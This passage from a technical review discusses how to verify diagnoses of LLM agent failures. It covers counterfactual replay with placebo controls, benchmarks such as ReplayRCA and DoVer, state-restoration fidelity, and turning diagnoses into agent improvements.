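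All these results should be compared with simple rules, such as always naming the first step. Who&When labels the earliest decisive error, which favours steps near the start, so this rule might do better than a random guess. Zhang, Yin and colleagues compare their prompts with random guessing, and Zheng and colleagues compare their probe with prompts, but neither comparison measures how well a step's position alone predicts the failing step. The DuoTrace tests come closest, because they include a filter that keeps only the first steps of the trace. DuoTrace beat this filter with every judge, so its gains don't come just from favouring early steps. A suitable control for Zheng and colleagues' probe would be a second probe that receives only each step's position and the length of the trace.

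## Does correcting the suspected step change the outcome?

Scores for finding the failing step measure agreement with a label, which is somebody's judgement about a run that happened only once. To say that step 4 caused Run C to fail is to predict that the agent would have refunded the right item if it had checked the warehouse at that step. A developer can test this prediction by rerunning the agent from step 4 with the check inserted, but can't confirm it by reading the log more carefully.

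### From an account of the log to an experiment

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, reviewed the labels of 29 Who&When runs and considered 14 of them uncertain. In nine of those 14 runs, the agents had made several separate attempts at the task, each with its own mistake. In seven of the 14, the reviewers found no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5 matched 53% of the certain labels but only 7% of the uncertain ones.

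Counting what failed runs have in common doesn't show what caused the failures either. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) gives an example from a set of agent-safety tests. There, 84.9% of the successful attacks reached the agent through a service's response, but 84.6% of the tests delivered the attack that way. The first figure may therefore only reflect how the benchmark was designed, rather than a weak spot in the agent.

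Counterfactual replay tests a diagnosis directly. The developer restores the environment and the conversation to the moment before the suspected step, then runs the same agent several times from the corrected action and several times from the original one. Canale and Soulis call the runs from the original action a placebo. The difference in success rate between the two sets of runs is the effect of the correction, which is the gain defined earlier.

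Suppose a developer tests the warehouse check at step 4 of Run C with 20 continuations of each kind. The agent succeeds in 14 of the 20 with the check inserted and in 5 of the 20 with its original action, so the effect is 0.70 − 0.25 = 0.45. The usual approximation gives this 95% interval:

0.45 ± 1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 20 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 20) = 0.45 ± 0.28

The true effect is therefore probably between 0.17 and 0.73. The check helps, but 20 continuations are too few to tell whether it helps a little or a lot. Without the placebo, the developer would credit the check with all 14 successes, although about five would probably have happened anyway. A useless change, such as rereading the refund policy, would also seem to repair the run a quarter of the time.

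### How well can models repair a failed run?

Canale and Soulis turned this procedure into a benchmark, ReplayRCA. Its tests run in OpsWorld, a simulated back office of an online shop, where agents handle late deliveries, product recalls and damaged stock. A program checks the final records exactly, including refunds to the cent. Before each test, the software repeats the recorded actions up to the chosen step and confirms that every result matches the original run byte for byte.

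The failures come from small models. Canale and Soulis kept a failure only if the agent also failed at least one of two further attempts at the task. They then replayed the agent's own action at its first irreversible step five times, and discarded the failure if more than one continuation succeeded. This left 62 failed runs, averaging 66 steps.

Each of 13 models read the failed runs and named a step and a single replacement action for each one. The software deleted free-text reasons from these actions and shortened other text, so a model couldn't pass the agent a plan. The agent then continued five times from the replacement and five times from its original action. The table shows six of the models. Its placebo column is the difference between the other two columns.

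| Model | Success after replacement | Success after original action (placebo) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 55.8% | 4.5% | 51.3 points |
| Kimi K3 | 53.5% | 5.1% | 48.4 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.6% | 5.4% | 45.2 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.7% | 6.8% | 42.9 points |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.7% | 11.6% | 36.1 points |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 34.5% | 2.2% | 32.3 points |

The best model repaired only about half of the failures, and there were five that no model repaired. The ranking of the models means little, because none of the 78 pairwise differences between them was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning effort, and Haiku's effect rose to 47.4 points at the highest setting.

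As a control, Canale and Soulis picked a step at random and replayed the agent's original action there. The agent then succeeded 27.7% of the time, so a method that diagnosed nothing would seem to repair more than a quarter of the failures. They write that this control removes that amount from every score, but their table implies that it removed only 2 to 12 points from the models' scores. One likely reason is that the models tended to choose late steps, which leave the agent less of the run to redo.

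Replay also ranks models differently from labels. When Canale and Soulis used the step most other models chose as the label, GPT-6 Astra would have ranked first instead of eighth. They also cite a 2026 finding by Naagarajan and Streif that always naming the last step is right 67 to 96% of the time on existing benchmarks. Under replay, forcing GPT-6.1 Sol to change the last step cut its effect from 45.2 to 28.1 points.

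One failure shows how much the choice of step and action matters. A customer was owed compensation for late deliveries. The agent issued the refunds, but its email to her lacked something the checker required.

| Proposed correction | Models | Success after replacement | Success after original action | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the email at step 43 | 7 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 80 points |
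| Rewrite the email at step 43 | 2 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 60 points |
| Open a particular order at step 34 | 2 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 60 points |
| Open a different order at step 34 | 1 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 20 points |
| Increase a refund at step 42 | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 points |

The last correction broke a run that often recovered without it. Replaying step 42 unchanged let the agent write its email again, and it got the email right in three of five attempts. Each of these effects is a very rough estimate because it rests on only five continuations. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed all 62 failures a second time, the average effect of its corrections changed by less than 4 points, but the effect on an individual failure changed by 21 points on average.

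These results apply to failures that an agent tends to repeat. An agent can fix a chance failure by trying again, and better agents may have more chance failures. Canale and Soulis looked for repeatable failures in 210 attempts by a stronger model, Qwen 3.8 Flash. They found three candidates, but the agent recovered from each in at least 60% of replays without correction. The pool of failures is also narrow, since 41 of the 62 came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

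### Explaining a failure and preventing one

A second test used the same 62 failed runs and 25 successful ones. A supervising model received each irreversible action, such as a refund, before it took effect. The model could replace one action per run and had no information about whether the run would fail.

GPT-6.1 Sol was about 15 points less effective here than when it diagnosed the same failures afterwards. It was the only one of four models with a clear gap between the two tests. Sol intervened in every failing run, but 81% of its interventions made the agent read something, compared with 41 to 48% for the other supervisors. An agent that has just read the right document can still make the same mistake later.

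The two best supervisors were Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small open-weight model. Each of the five supervisors intervened in 1 to 8 of the 25 successful runs, and these interventions rarely affected the outcome. But 71% of the runs in this test would have failed without intervention. Where nearly every run succeeds, most interventions could be false alarms.

### Replay without a placebo

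DoVer, a system by Ma and colleagues, tests diagnoses of why a group of agents failed. It splits a failed run into separate attempts, and a language model proposes a faulty step in each. DoVer then rewrites the coordinating agent's plan, or its instructions to another agent, and resumes the run from that point three times.

A diagnosis counts as validated if at least two of the three runs succeed. It counts as refuted if the agents follow the edit at least twice but make little or no progress. In one refuted case, the model's diagnosis was that a browsing agent had failed to find a file, but the agent had already opened it, so telling it to open the file changed nothing.

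| Tasks | Edits tested | Runs that succeeded | Validated | Partly validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench (web tasks) | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA, all levels | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| GSMPlus (mathematics) | 198 | 49.0% | – | – | – | – |

Many of the inconclusive results occurred because the agents could not carry out the edit. The browsing agent, for example, had no tool for jumping to the bottom of a page and couldn't process PDFs. After Ma and colleagues fixed both problems, DoVer repaired three cases that had been inconclusive. Replay can reveal a missing ability even when it can't test the diagnosis. A "refuted" diagnosis may still be partly right, because a run with two errors can fail after the agent corrects one.

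The main results have no placebo, so they don't show how many runs would have succeeded without the edit. Suppose the edits did nothing and every replay had a 17.6% chance of success. At least two of three runs would then succeed about 8% of the time, half the validated share on the two harder sets. Luck could account for more than that if the chance recoveries were concentrated in a few easy tasks. A placebo is most needed for the mathematics result, because the agents had solved 91% of those problems on the first attempt and another attempt might have fixed many of the failures.

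Ma and colleagues compared DoVer with two methods that ask the agents to reconsider at the end of a run. Neither method repaired any of 26 failed GAIA cases, but each gave the agents only one extra pass, whereas DoVer made about 12 attempts per case. All these agents used GPT-4o.

*Repair or Resample?* (2026) also distinguishes correcting a recorded failure from getting a different run that happens to succeed. It concludes that success after a complete rerun isn't enough to show that the original fault is gone. Canale and Soulis report that unguided reruns repaired only 6.9% of failures in that study. The rate was four times as high when they replayed random steps in OpsWorld, so researchers have to measure it for their own tasks.

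Chen and colleagues instead used replay to improve their judge's agreement with TraceElephant's labels. The judge proposed up to three suspected steps and described what each should have produced. The software then replayed the run, changed the suspected step's input to steer the agent away from the mistake, and monitored the next three steps. This raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, or only about seven more runs out of 220. When the judge wasn't given the task's correct answer, accuracy rose from 26.1% to 27.6%.

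The replays stopped after three steps, so they tested whether the agent's behaviour improved, not whether the task succeeded. Chen and colleagues chose this limit because many systems had deeper design faults that one correction couldn't overcome, and because chance differences accumulate over a longer run. Both reasons are sensible, but TraceElephant defines the cause as the step at which failure became inevitable, and replays this short can't confirm that.

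### Was the state really restored?

A replay is a valid test only if the restored run starts from the state the original run was in. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that attributing an agent's behaviour to something in its history should meet two conditions. The same agent should continue from the same restored state, with a history that differs only in the respect the explanation names, and researchers should report a "replay certificate", a measured rate at which restored runs agree with an unedited reference run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no such rate in the methods they reviewed, which include DoVer, TraceElephant and *Causal Agent Replay*.

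Changing only the history can greatly affect whether a model corrects an error. In one cited experiment, researchers took a wrong claim from a model's own reasoning and presented the identical text as coming from a user, a tool or memory. The models then explicitly corrected it 23 to 93 percentage points more often than when it appeared in their own reasoning.

But the edited history must still match the state of the environment. If the developer deleted the wrong refund from the conversation after step 7 of Run C but left it in the database, the agent would be in a situation that couldn't have arisen. To test the refund's full effect, the developer would have to restart the run from a point before the payment.

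Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested whether restoring a saved state reproduces the original run, using 24 states from a benchmark whose tools sometimes fail at random. A fixed program replaced the agent, so any difference had to come from the environment. The five copies of each state always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when tools failed 20% of the time.

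The missing information was the position in the random number sequence. The original run had already used some of the sequence, while every copy started from the beginning, so comparing the copies only with one another would have missed the fault. Saving and restoring the position removed all the differences. The final scores agreed in every case even without this fix. The experiment doesn't show whether such differences would change a language model's behavior.

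In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) re-executed the code from all 71 failed runs in a set of old recordings of an agent using AppWorld's simulated apps. A replay passed if its printed outputs, database changes and test results all matched the original. With the recorded settings, 42 replays passed. When they reset the random-number generator before every interaction, 68 passed.

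Most of the 26 extra passes involved harmless differences. In 25 of the runs that failed at first, the mismatch was in the expiry text of a login token, and at least 24 of these ended with the correct database. Only four runs ended with different data. A developer who required identical text would therefore reject many usable replays. The rejected runs also wouldn't be a random sample. With the recorded settings, none of the 20 runs that used more than one app passed, but 18 of them passed after the resets.

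Replays with matching records can also differ in ways that matter later. In one run, both ways of replaying produced the same outputs, data and test results, but one created 20 different login tokens and the other created the same token repeatedly. Liu and Lu then added a short program that logged out with the latest token and tried to change a playlist with the first one. This worked in the replay with 20 different tokens. In the other replay, the first and latest tokens were the same, so logging out had cancelled the token and the request failed.

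Correcting an agent can reveal this kind of hidden difference because the agent then does something it never did in the original run. Liu and Lu didn't test any corrections, so we don't know how often such a difference would change a verdict about a repair. ReplayRCA is less vulnerable to this problem than most systems because OpsWorld keeps its entire state in one data structure and its tools are deterministic.

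Restored runs don't always have to repeat the original word for word. To learn whether a correction raises the success rate, a developer only needs them to succeed as often as runs from the original situation would. Pakhomov and Nijkamp accept an approximate match if researchers choose the margin in advance and measure it against runs with an unedited history. Exact replay may be impossible anyway when the model runs on another company's servers.

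### Actions that nobody can replay

This standard is hard to apply to most real failures because they happen outside a simulator. A shop can't return a customer to the mood she was in before she read a wrong email. Ma and colleagues found that even in test systems, adding the ability to save and resume runs took considerable engineering work.

A log can still establish what happened. The log of Run C shows that the agent opened the lamp order, never looked up a parcel and told the customer that her return had arrived. The agent therefore broke the policy and made a claim without evidence, which may be all an auditor needs to know. But the log doesn't show that the check would have made the run succeed.

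A developer with a complete log can also replay a single decision. *Beyond Skill Evolution* describes a system that keeps the history up to a decision fixed, edits the text the model sees, and samples the next action several times with each version of the text. No tool runs, so the test is safe even when the next action is a payment. If the Run C agent asks for the warehouse record once the policy appears at the end of its context, the policy was probably too hard to notice in its original position. The test doesn't show what would have happened after the lookup.

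Pakhomov and Nijkamp also allow for failures that nobody can replay. Researchers could validate a diagnostic method on a representative set of replayable failures and report its error rate, instead of testing every failure. A shop could validate the method in a test copy of its systems and then apply it to logs of real conversations. The error rate would hold for those logs only if the test failures resembled the real ones.

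### Does a correct diagnosis lead to a better agent?

Repairing one run helps one customer, but to keep the agent from repeating the mistake, developers also need to turn the diagnosis into a change that works on new tasks.

AgentDebug, published by Zhu and colleagues in 2025, works only on single runs. Pakhomov and Nijkamp write that it reruns the agent from the critical error with feedback, but that its paper doesn't explain how it restores the run. According to Canale and Soulis, it has no placebo that repeats the original action at the same step. It is therefore unclear whether its repairs work because of the diagnosis or because the agent gets another attempt.

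*Beyond Skill Evolution* uses its diagnoses to change how the harness manages context. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, two rounds of changes raised scores on all three benchmarks, including on tasks that the system hadn't used for diagnosis. On two of the benchmarks, however, the gains on these unseen tasks were about two tasks out of 65 and three out of 98. After one round with GPT-5.6 Luna, accuracy on a set of search questions rose by 10.5 points for those used in diagnosis and fell by 6.1 points for the others.

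The largest practical test is at Keeta, a food-delivery business owned by the Chinese company Meituan. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service agent there that learns from its own failures. An outside model inspects conversations and attributes each confirmed failure to the agent's model, its instructions, a tool or the inspection itself. Where possible, it replays the case while changing one of these at a time. Only failures of the agent's model become training data, so that the agent's model doesn't learn to work around a broken tool.

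For each of those failures, the system finds the first wrong decision and writes the smallest correction that the agent could have justified at that moment. In one example, a tool reported only that an order was "not picked up", but the agent told the customer the food was still being prepared. The correction can remove that claim, but it can't add an order status that came in later. A copy of the model is then given the diagnosis and the correction, and it guides the training of the ordinary model, which is given neither.

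Over five rounds, the share of the agent's conversations with a confirmed fault fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, compared with 4.60% for GPT-5.4, the model the agent was meant to replace. User satisfaction rose from 4.6 points below GPT-5.4's to 1.7 points above it. These results are good evidence that the whole process improved the agent. They are weaker evidence that the diagnoses were correct, because the system checks whether a correction is acceptable but doesn't replay the conversation with the correction to see whether it would have ended well.

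CARE's training permanently changes the agent, so a better control than retrying would be to train the same model in the same way on corrections at randomly chosen steps. Jiang and colleagues instead kept the diagnoses the same and varied how the model learned from the corrections, which greatly changed the results. Ordinary imitation of the corrections broke down during training. Another standard method taught the model to hand customers to a person immediately, so it passed only 15.1% of simulated cases, compared with 94.1% for the method they adopted.

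The test of DeFA with Trace2Skill described earlier is the cleanest comparison so far, because the same system wrote guidance from two different analyses of the failures. Accuracy was higher with DeFA's diagnoses, which suggests that better diagnoses can improve an agent, although those diagnoses may also have been more detailed or easier to turn into advice.
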